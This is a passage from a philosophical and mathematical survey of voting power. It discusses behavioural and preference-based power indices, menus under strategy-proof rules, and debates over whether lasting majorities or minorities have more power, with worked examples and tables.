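In this example the voter votes yes half the time, so it is clear how to combine the two chances. Kaniovski and Leech (2009), in *A behavioral power index*, consider a voter who favours one side. Suppose she is critical 90 per cent of the time when she votes yes and never when she votes no. If each chance is weighted by how often she votes that way, she is critical 81 per cent of the time when she votes yes on nine proposals in ten, but only 9 per cent when she votes yes on one in ten. They reject this weighting as an example of Morriss's exercise fallacy, which confuses having power with using it. A voter has a sovereign right to vote either way,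 so they give the two chances equal weight, which makes her power 0.45.

They also work through a case with the same winning coalitions as [3; 2, 1, 1] and invented frequencies for the eight divisions. In this case the second voter says yes 60 per cent of the time and the third 80 per cent:

| Voter | Critical when voting yes | Critical when voting no | Kaniovski and Leech's index |
|---|---|---|---|
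| Voter 1 | 0.912 | 0.772 | 0.842 |
| Voter 2 | 0.027 | 0.110 | 0.068 |
| Voter 3 | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.192 |

Equal weighting does not always remove the effect of the voter's own habits, however. Suppose that voters 1 and 3 leave voter 2 an opportunity on half of all proposals and that she votes by tossing a coin. She is critical half the time whether she votes yes or no, so her index is 1/2. Now suppose that she votes yes whenever she has an opportunity and still tosses a coin on the other proposals, while the other two vote as before. She votes yes three quarters of the time and is critical in two thirds of those cases, but she is never critical when she votes no. Equal weighting therefore gives her an index of 1/3, although her opportunities are the same and her ordinary chance of being critical is still 1/2.

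This is a problem by Kaniovski and Leech's own standard, since they say that how a voter votes when the others are tied is irrelevant to her power. Their index makes more sense when the others react to her vote. If a leader's voting yes leads to a close vote among the others and her voting no leads to a one-sided one, her ordinary chance of being critical depends on how often she votes yes, and the index removes this effect. Kaniovski and Leech consider it immaterial whether she influences the others or merely votes like them, but we need to know which is true to decide which average to use.

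Kaniovski and Leech applied the index to three groups of nine justices on the US Supreme Court, using 416, 1,110 and 683 cases. Each justice would have a power of 0.273 if all divisions were equally likely, but the actual figures ranged from 0.009 to 0.142 because the justices agreed so often. In *A Behavioural Power Index*, the 2007 version of the paper, they point out that such agreement often gives voters the result they want, but they do not count this as power.

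### Whether power depends on what people want

Preferences raise the same question as votes, since people usually vote for what they want. Napel and Widgrén propose measuring a person's power by how far the result would move if she wanted something slightly different. Suppose three people decide by simple majority what share of a budget to spend on roads, so the result is the median of their ideal shares. Voters 2 and 3 want 0.4 and 0.6. If voter 1 wants 0.5, the result is 0.5, and any small change in her ideal moves it by the same amount, so her power is 1. If she wants 0.1, the result is 0.4 and a small change in her ideal has no effect, so her power is 0.

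This is a person's power over one particular decision. Her power before anyone's preferences are known is the average of this over the preferences that people might have. If those preferences are given suitable probabilities, the average for a yes-or-no vote is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure or the Shapley–Shubik index, apart from a change of scale.

The method can also measure the advantage of drafting a proposal, which the usual indices leave out. Napel and Widgrén consider a proposer who offers a number between 0 and 1 to five voters. The proposal needs four yes-votes, and if it fails the result is 0. A voter accepts any number less than twice her ideal, because it is closer to her ideal than 0 is. The proposer therefore offers his own ideal or twice the second-lowest of the voters' ideals, whichever is smaller. If all six ideals are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0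 and 1, the proposer's average power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15.

In *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Braham and Holler (2005) reject preference-based indices altogether. They argue, as Braham had before, that power is an ability that comes from the rules of a game, regardless of what the players want. Napel and Widgrén (2005) replied in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that preferences help determine which outcomes are possible as well as which ones occur.

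The budget example supports Braham and Holler on one point. Voter 1's power falls from 1 to 0 when her ideal moves from 0.5 to 0.1, although the rule and the other two voters stay the same. She could still get any share between 0.4 and 0.6 if she wanted it. It seems wrong to say that she has lost power because she now wants something she cannot get.

It is less clear that the other voters' preferences are irrelevant. If voters 2 and 3 both want 0.4, voter 1 cannot change the result. Kaniovski and Leech therefore agree with Braham and Holler that a voter's own preferences should not count when measuring that voter's power, but agree with Napel and Widgrén that the other voters' preferences should.

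Holler and Nurmi (2013), in *An Introduction to Power, Voting, and Voting Power*, compare preferences to water in a bucket. Pouring in water shows whether the bucket leaks, but the water is not part of the bucket. They argue that Napel and Widgrén's average similarly uses preferences only as a tool for measuring power, because it covers every preference of a certain kind. This describes the average fairly, but not a person's power over one decision, which depends on what the people involved actually want.

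### The menu that the others leave

Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, turn this compromise into a general method. They define a voter's *menu* as the set of all results she could bring about if her own preferences changed and everyone else's stayed fixed. In the budget example, voter 1's menu is every share from 0.4 to 0.6, whatever her own ideal is. Napel and Widgrén had mentioned a similar measure in a footnote, the distance between the highest and lowest results a player could produce while the others' actions stay the same.

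In a yes-or-no vote, a critical voter has two results on her menu, pass and fail, and a voter who is not critical has only one. If ψ is her chance of being critical, then

expected menu size = 2ψ + 1(1 − ψ) = 1 + ψ.

Voter 2's expected menu size under [3; 2, 1, 1] is therefore 1.25 if the others vote by tossing coins, and about 1.17 if they share an unknown probability of voting yes. How she tends to vote does not affect her expected menu size. In the example where voter 2 began to vote yes at every opportunity, it is 1.5 before and after the change.

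The menu also clarifies the connection between opportunity and success. Basteck and Lojkine study only *strategy-proof* rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. Under such a rule, a person always gets the option she likes best from her menu. If her own preferences are equally likely to be in any order and are independent of everyone else's, then

chance of getting her favourite = expected menu size / number of options.

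For a vote between two options, the formula is Penrose's identity again, and voter 2's chance is 1.25/2 = 5/8. The formula also covers choices among more than two options. If three people each take one of three objects in turn, the first has three objects on her menu, the second two and the third one, so their chances of getting their favourites are 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

Basteck and Lojkine prove a stronger result that does not involve probabilities. They assume any option might be a person's favourite and compare two strategy-proof rules. The first gives her a result at least as good as the second does, whatever she and the others want, if and only if her menu under the first always includes everything on her menu under the second. A dummy who agrees with a dictator gets what she wants, but only while their wishes match. A rule that protected her from every possible disagreement would have to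 give her more choice.

A vote gives everyone the same result, so a person who influences her own result also influences everyone else's. For settings where people can get different results, Basteck and Lojkine separate *freedom*, a person's influence over what she gets, from *power over others*, her influence over what they get. Suppose the second and third people in the example both prefer object a to b and b to c. The first person can choose any of the three objects for herself, but she can affect the second person's result only by taking a, which leaves him with b.

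Basteck and Lojkine believe that menus meet the main objections to including preferences. Felsenthal and Machover worried that a measure of actual power would describe what people do get instead of what they can get. A menu contains everything a voter could get, given what the others want. It also meets Braham and Holler's objection that a person's own wishes should not affect her power. Those who prefer a priori power can average the menus over all the preferences the others might have.

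This answer is convincing about the voter's own preferences, but it does not settle the disagreement about other voters' preferences. Suppose two members of a committee of three always vote yes. The third member's menu always contains only one result, so on Basteck and Lojkine's account she has no actual influence. Braham and Holler would say that she has the same power as the others, because the rule gives all three the same vote. This is close to the disagreement about ability and ableness. Each side can get a figure from the menu, but they would still disagree about which figure to call power.

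Keeping the others' preferences fixed also leaves out any influence a voter has on how the others vote, as when one justice follows another. Basteck and Lojkine hope to extend the method to cases where people adapt to one another's choices.

### When there are more than two options

Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, extend the Penrose–Banzhaf measure to votes among three or more candidates. They treat all combinations of the voters' rankings as equally likely, change one voter's ranking at random, and calculate the probability that a different candidate wins. With three candidates, a dictator can change their ranking in five ways, but one of these only swaps the two lower candidates and so does not change the winner. The paper therefore rescales the measure so that a dictator has a power of 1. With two candidates, the rescaled measure equals the Penrose–Banzhaf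 measure.

The economist Itai Sher argues that such measures can overstate a voter's freedom of choice. In *Freedom and Voting Power* (2018), he says that when there are more than two candidates, the chance of being critical is only an upper bound on voting power. According to Basteck and Lojkine, Sher's 2025 work argues that the overstatement occurs under rules that voters can manipulate by misreporting their preferences.

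A small election illustrates the problem. Two voters rank candidates a, b and c. Each candidate gets one point for a first place, two for a second and three for a third, and the candidate with the fewest points wins. If there is a tie, the winner is the tied candidate who comes first in the alphabet. The first voter's ranking is a, b, c. The second voter can produce these results:

| Second voter's ranking | Points for a, b and c | Winner |
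|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2, 4, 6 | a |
| a, c, b | 2, 5, 5 | a |
| b, a, c | 3, 3, 6 | a |
| b, c, a | 4, 3, 5 | b |
| c, a, b | 3, 5, 4 | a |
| c, b, a | 4, 4, 4 | a |

The second voter is critical because she can make either a or b win. If she could choose between them directly, she would always get the one she prefers, but honest voting achieves this for only four of her six possible rankings. If she ranks the candidates b, a, c or c, b, a, her honest vote makes a win, although she prefers b. Recording only that she can change the winner would not show how often honest voting gets her the result she prefers.

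Whatever her real ranking, she still has a full choice if she knows how the first voter has voted, because she can vote b, c, a to elect b. Without that knowledge, misreporting her ranking may make things worse for her. Suppose that her real ranking is b, a, c and the first voter's is c, a, b. Voting honestly produces a three-way tie, which a wins. Voting b, c, a instead elects c, the candidate she likes least. The freedom her vote gives her therefore depends on what she knows about the other vote as well as on which results she could bring about.

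Basteck and Lojkine avoid this difficulty by considering only strategy-proof rules, but this excludes most elections with three or more candidates. The reason is a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s, which Mossel (2020) explains in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*. If voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, every rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences. The theorem does not apply to the budget vote because each voter there must prefer shares closer to her ideal. Someone who wants 0.1 cannot like 0.6 better than 0.4, and she gains nothing by pretending to want a different share.

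## Whether members of a lasting majority have more power

Some minorities lose vote after vote, although each member has the same vote as everyone else. In two 2021 articles, Abizadeh argued that members of such minorities have less power than members of the majority, not merely less success. On this view, a voter gains power when many others are disposed to act as she wishes, "even if she has no power over them". Abizadeh calls this the *power of numbers*. Under majority rule, a voter has it if she can expect most of the others to support whatever she supports, on many issues and over a long time.

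According to *Partners and Patients*, a comment on another of Abizadeh's articles, Abizadeh defines a person's social power broadly, as the capacity to bring about an outcome with the help of some people and despite the resistance of others. Someone with two thirds of the electorate on her side has plenty of help and faces little effective resistance.

Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) concludes from this claim that equality among citizens sometimes requires unequal procedures, such as federalism. In *The Journal of Politics*, Abizadeh gives Black Americans and French-speaking Canadians as examples of people who would have less power than others if their votes merely had equal weight.

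On the older view, members of a lasting minority are unlucky but no less powerful. Barry's separation of success into decisiveness and luck allows for this, and Dowding built it into his definition of power. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes Dowding's account of power as the probability that a person gets what she wants if she acts, taken over everything other people might want. When other people's preferences change, her luck changes but her power does not. Dowding uses "systematic luck" for the advantages people get from their place in society without doing anything.

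### Holding the other votes fixed

Ingham and Kolodny test Abizadeh's claim on an extreme case. An electorate of 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters holds repeated plebiscites on white supremacy. Every white voter always votes yes, and every Black voter always votes no. No individual is ever critical, so everyone has zero chance of deciding the result.

The two groups have different partial efficacy scores. A proposal needs 1,500,001 votes, so each white voter's efficacy is 1,500,001/2,000,001, or about 0.75, while each Black voter's is 0. But these scores depend on how people actually vote, and Abizadeh accepts that to measure a voter's power we must also ask what would have happened if she had voted the other way.

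Suppose one voter changes her vote and nobody else does. A white voter who switches to no joins the losing side and scores 0. A Black voter who switches to yes joins the winning side, which then has 2,000,002 votes, and scores about 0.75. Each voter therefore scores about 0.75 by voting one way and 0 by voting the other, and the difference between the two groups is less than a millionth.

One might object that a white voter never votes no alone, because all white voters are certain to vote the same way. Ingham and Kolodny answer with the example of two newspapers that always report the same scandals. If one held back a story, the other might still print it. Bovens and Beisbart made a similar distinction between a justice who follows another and one who merely shares his opinions. To rule out influence between voters, Ingham and Kolodny suppose that everyone votes secretly and at the same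 time.

### Changing the causes of a vote

Abizadeh's claim therefore needs a different way of imagining the change. If a white voter voted no, one might reason, it could only be because the social forces that shape white voters' opinions had turned them all against the proposal. He would then still be in the majority. If a Black voter voted yes, similar reasoning would put all the white voters on the other side, and she would still lose. Philosophers call this *backtracking*: one reasons from an imagined event back to what must have caused it, and then forward to the other effects of that cause. It gives very different scores:

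| Voter and method | Efficacy of a yes | Efficacy of a no |
|---|---|---|
| White voter, other votes fixed | 0.75 | 0 |
| Black voter, other votes fixed | 0.75 | 0 |
| White voter, with backtracking | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Black voter, with backtracking | 0 | 0 |

Ingham and Kolodny doubt that backtracking reliably yields even these figures. Perhaps a white voter would vote no only if long conversations with a colleague had changed his mind about racial justice. The other white voters would then still vote yes, and his no vote would have as little effect on the result as a Black voter's. Even a thousand others changing their minds with him would hardly help. The power of numbers depends on which of these histories is likelier, but the minority's complaint does not seem to.

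Their main objection is that backtracking gives people powers they plainly lack. Suppose Jones reads the weather forecast each morning and prays for rain only when it predicts rain. On a dry day, we could reason that if he had prayed, the forecast must have predicted rain, and so it would probably have rained. This reasoning would give Jones power over the weather. But if we hold the morning's forecast fixed, his prayer makes no difference.

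The second example concerns votes, which help to cause results, whereas prayers do not cause rain. A boss threatens to dismiss anyone who votes for a union if the proposal fails, and every worker votes against it. With backtracking, if one worker had voted for the union, it would have been because the boss had never made the threat. The others would then have voted for it too, and she would have helped to pass it. Ingham and Kolodny say it would be "a cruel joke" for the boss to tell her that she has this power. They do not deny that the workers have this power as a group.

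This argument is strong for a single vote, but Abizadeh's claim concerns many votes over a long time, and one may feel that a voter's general power should not depend on what happened before today's ballot. Ingham and Kolodny agree that a measure can leave out the circumstances of one vote, but they deny that this requires backtracking. We can calculate a voter's power in each situation she might face, with the other votes fixed, and average the results. In the plebiscites, every voter always has one vote worth about 0.75 and one worth 0. If we weight the two equally, the average is about 3/8 for everyone, however many plebiscites we include.

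### A minority voter with more power

With the other votes fixed, a voter who usually loses can have more power than one who usually wins. In Ingham and Kolodny's example, five people decide by simple majority. Voter 1 belongs to a social minority and the others to the majority. Voters 4 and 5 always oppose voter 1. Voters 2 and 3 always vote alike, and they side with voter 1 with probability p, less than one half. They might do so when nobody has framed the question in racial terms.

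Take a vote in which voter 1 is in favour. (When she is against, the same reasoning applies with yes and no exchanged.) If she votes yes, she is critical with probability p and otherwise loses, so her expected efficacy is p. If she voted no instead, she would still be critical with probability p. Otherwise she would make the vote unanimous, and one of five winners has an efficacy of 3/5. Her expected efficacy would be

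p + 3/5(1 − p) = 3/5 + 2p/5.

Voter 5 is never critical. If he votes yes, he is one of four winners with probability p and otherwise loses. If he votes no, that probability is 1 − p. Each of four winners has an efficacy of 3/4, so his expected efficacy is 3p/4 if he votes yes and 3(1 − p)/4 if he votes no.

A yes from voter 1 always has the greater expected efficacy, since p is more than 3p/4. Her no does as well if

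3/5 + 2p/5 > 3/4 − 3p/4.

Multiplying by 20 gives 12 + 8p > 15 − 15p, so p must be greater than 3/23, or about 0.13. If p is 0.2, for example, voter 1 is on the losing side four times in five, but both her votes are worth more than voter 5's:

| Voter | Yes | No | Yes if p = 0.2 | No if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 3/5 + 2p/5 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 2 and 3 | p | 3/4 + p/4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 and 5 | 3p/4 | 3/4(1 − p) | 0.15 | 0.60 |

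The result does not depend on Abizadeh's exact fractions. Suppose that a winner scores f₃, f₄ or f₅ when three, four or five people are on the winning side, and that the score falls as that side grows. The threshold is then

(f₄ − f₅) / (f₃ + f₄ − f₅),

which is always less than one half. With scores of 1, 3/4 and 3/5, it is 3/23. (The article's appendix misprints f₄ as 4/5, which would make the threshold 1/6.)

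Ingham and Kolodny compare voter 1 only with voter 5. Voters 2 and 3 are also in the majority, and the table shows that their votes are worth at least as much as voter 1's. The example therefore refutes the general claim that being in the majority brings more power, but it does not show that minorities usually have more. It depends on voter 1, who is in the minority, sometimes finding just enough allies. If p were 0, a "no" from voter 1 would be worth 3/5 and one from voter 5 would be worth 3/4, although voter 5's advantage almost disappears in a large electorate.

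Backtracking makes the comparison much more favourable to voter 5, but not in every case. With backtracking, we would expect voters 4 and 5 to oppose voter 1 whichever way she voted, and voters 2 and 3 to join her with probability p. Either vote by her would have an expected efficacy of p, while either vote by voter 5 would have (3/4)(1 − p). If p were between 3/7 and 1/2, voter 1 would still have more power than voter 5, although she would lose more often than she won. So even with backtracking, belonging to the usual majority does not guarantee more power by Abizadeh's measure.

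### Racial minorities and Bolsheviks

Abizadeh defines a persistent minority by its members' position in society, such as their language, race, class or region, and not by their opinions. One reason is that libertarians and Bolsheviks also lose most votes, and Abizadeh thinks it would be absurd to change the constitution to compensate them. The other is that measuring a voter's power requires considering what would happen if she wanted something else. If her wants made her a member of the minority, imagining different ones would take her out of it, and the measure would not capture her disadvantage.

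Ingham and Kolodny reply that we can identify people by their actual opinions and still ask what would happen if those same people changed them. They compare this to asking what would follow if every student in a class got more than the median grade. The question makes sense if it refers to the actual median, though it sounds incoherent. If the actual median is a B, the question is what would follow if everyone got more than a B.

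They then apply backtracking to politics. Suppose that 1,000,000 people always vote as the Bolshevik leaders advise and 2,000,001 always vote the opposite way. If one of the party's followers voted no, it could only be because the leaders had told them all to. Their opponents would then all vote yes, and the follower would still lose. This reasoning is as good as the reasoning about race, so if it shows that racial minorities lack power, it also shows that Bolsheviks do.

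A defender of Abizadeh could say that people choose their politics but not their race. That may be a good reason to compensate one group and not the other, but it does not show that they differ in power. The majority also doesn't have to last. If a singer's fans were a majority for one day and voted however the singer did, backtracking would give each fan more power that day than anyone who wasn't a fan.

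### Getting one's way without acting

In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) has since defended a wider idea of power that could support the claim about majorities. Abizadeh argues that people can have power without acting, and even without playing any part in causing what happens. A mafia godfather whose men carry out his wishes before he utters them is powerful partly because he does not have to give orders. Abizadeh calls this *elicitory* power. The paper does not cite Ingham and Kolodny's article, though Abizadeh thanks both of them for comments.

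The case closest to a lasting majority is a small-business owner who cannot move his business because of family responsibilities. Hundreds of similar owners can move, so the government keeps taxes low to stop them leaving. The immobile owner gets the low taxes he wants, although his wishes have no effect on the government. Abizadeh still says that this owner has power, because the results follow his wishes. If small businesses came to need better-educated workers, he and the other owners would prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes.

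Abizadeh distinguishes power from mere benefit. Someone with a reliable supply of clean water has no power over what comes out of the tap, because she would still get water if she wanted kombucha. A neighbour who happens to splash water on her dry garden also gives her no power, unless the neighbour's actions depend in some way on what she wants.

This clearly distinguishes power from luck, but it does not avoid the objection to backtracking. If the immobile owner alone came to want higher taxes, taxes would stay low. To say that taxes follow his wishes, we have to suppose that whatever changed his mind also changed the other owners' minds. If Jones, besides praying according to the forecast, came to want whatever weather it predicted, the weather would follow his wishes in the same way. Abizadeh could exclude Jones by requiring that the connection come from a person's place in society, but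 it is not obvious why a social cause should turn a coincidence of wishes into power when the weather does not.

The new account does deal better with the threatened workers. It measures their power by what would happen if they wanted something different, not if they voted differently. Workers who want the union and fail to get it do not have elicitory power over the result, whatever they would have done without the threat.

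The main difficulty for a theory of voting is that elicitory power doesn't require a vote. A white child in the plebiscite example, whose opinions come from the same social causes as the white adults', would have it too. So would a dummy whose opinions always matched a dictator's because the two belonged to the same class. One may want a word for this advantage, but it is not evidence that the majority's votes are more powerful than the minority's.

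### What citizens should have equally

Abizadeh thinks that political equality may also require attention to inequalities in these passive forms of power. Ingham and Kolodny doubt that political equality requires equal a posteriori power, because people whom both parties are courting have more of it than loyal supporters of either, and nobody considers this undemocratic. They add that a constitution that equalised such power would have to change whenever opinions did, much as Gelman and colleagues argued about electoral votes. In *Representative Democracy and Social Equality* (2021), Ingham also objects to the view that every inequality in political power departs from democracy.

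Ingham and Kolodny also give an example in which thinking for oneself creates an inequality. Three people decide by simple majority. At first they always vote alike, yes half the time and no the other half, so their power is equal. Then voter 1 starts to vote independently, while voters 2 and 3 keep voting together. If political equality required equal a posteriori power, voter 1 would have a reason not to become independent.

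Their figures give each voter an efficacy of 1/3 in a unanimous vote among three, but the correct score by the recursive measure, u, is 2/3. Voter 1 scores u when the other two agree with her, which happens half the time, and 0 when they do not, so each of her votes is worth u/2. Voter 3 always votes with voter 2. Voter 2 scores u if voter 1 agrees and 1 if voter 1 does not, so the vote she casts is worth u/2 + 1/2. If she voted the other way while voter 3's vote stayed the same, she would be critical half the time and lose the other half, so that vote is worth 1/2.

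| Voter and vote | With u = 1/3 | With u = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, either vote | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Voter 2, the vote she casts | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Voter 2, the opposite vote, voter 3 fixed | 1/2 | 1/2 |

(With backtracking, voter 3 would change with voter 2, and both of voter 2's votes would be worth the higher figure.) Voter 1 has less power than voter 2 in every version, so the point still holds, but the correct score makes the change clearer. With the other votes fixed, each voter at first had one vote worth 2/3 and one worth 0, an average of 1/3. After voter 1 becomes independent, her average is still 1/3, but the other two voters' averages rise to 2/3. She has made them more powerful without losing any power, whereas with backtracking her power falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

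Most philosophers who write about political equality think that citizens need equal *opportunity* for influence, not equal influence. They argue that power is an ability, which people have whether or not they use it. They also see nothing wrong with someone who is enthusiastic about politics having more influence than someone who prefers to stay at home. Wodak's *What Is the Point of Political Equality?* (2024) uses a case from Australian history to argue against this view.

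In 1962 Australia gave all Indigenous citizens the right to vote in federal elections. Until 1983, however, it exempted them from the duty to enrol that applied to everyone else and kept turnout at about 95 per cent. Historians whom Wodak cites report that legislators wanted to avoid international embarrassment but feared a backlash if Aboriginal voters appeared to affect an election. The exemption made Indigenous citizens less likely to vote, but it did not reduce their opportunity to vote. It left them freer than other citizens, who faced a fine of twenty dollars for not voting.

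The exemption also did not reduce their voting power, because the usual indices do not depend on how likely a person is to vote. Wodak concludes that the law made Indigenous citizens politically unequal by reducing their actual influence, so equal influence is what matters. This view supports compulsory voting for everyone.

One could reply that the exemption was wrong only because it was discriminatory. Wodak answers that if the state chose the exempt citizens by lot, they would still have a complaint about political inequality. This is less convincing than the historical case, because someone exempted by lot could vote whenever she liked and might reasonably think she had gained a freedom.

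It is also unclear whether equal influence would help a lasting minority. Wodak assumes that two people who both vote contribute equally, even if only one of them is critical. On that assumption, everyone in the plebiscites already has equal influence. If we instead measure influence by the efficacy of the votes people actually cast, each white voter has an influence of 0.75 and each Black voter has none. So even people who agree that influence should be equal need to decide whether a losing vote contributes anything.

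Wodak says that Abizadeh's measure explains why minorities who are always outvoted have less power, but not why minorities who often abstain do. This is true if the measure assumes that everyone votes. But the idea of a power of numbers also seems to apply to turnout. A citizen whose likely allies stay home has fewer people acting with her, just as she would if they voted for the other side.

Ingham and Kolodny mention three other explanations of what is wrong in the plebiscites, without developing them. One is that the white voters have more power as a group. If they all voted no, white supremacy would fail, whereas the Black voters cannot change the result even together. The minority is weak as a group only because of how the majority votes. If the white voters tossed coins, about a million would vote yes, and the million Black voters together could almost always decide the result. An account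 of group power therefore has to be a posteriori, and it must also specify which groups count, since one can divide a society in many ways.

Another explanation is that the minority never gets what it wants. Equal success would answer this complaint, but if the two groups always disagree, each would have to win half the time. With a majority of two to one, the average citizen's chance of success would then fall from about 2/3 to 1/2. Bolsheviks who always lost would have the same claim to equal success.

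The remaining explanation is that the policy itself oppresses Black citizens. This explains why losing these plebiscites is so much worse than losing a long series of votes about the colour of public buildings, and why equal success would not be enough, since a fair lottery between the two sides would still impose white supremacy half the time.
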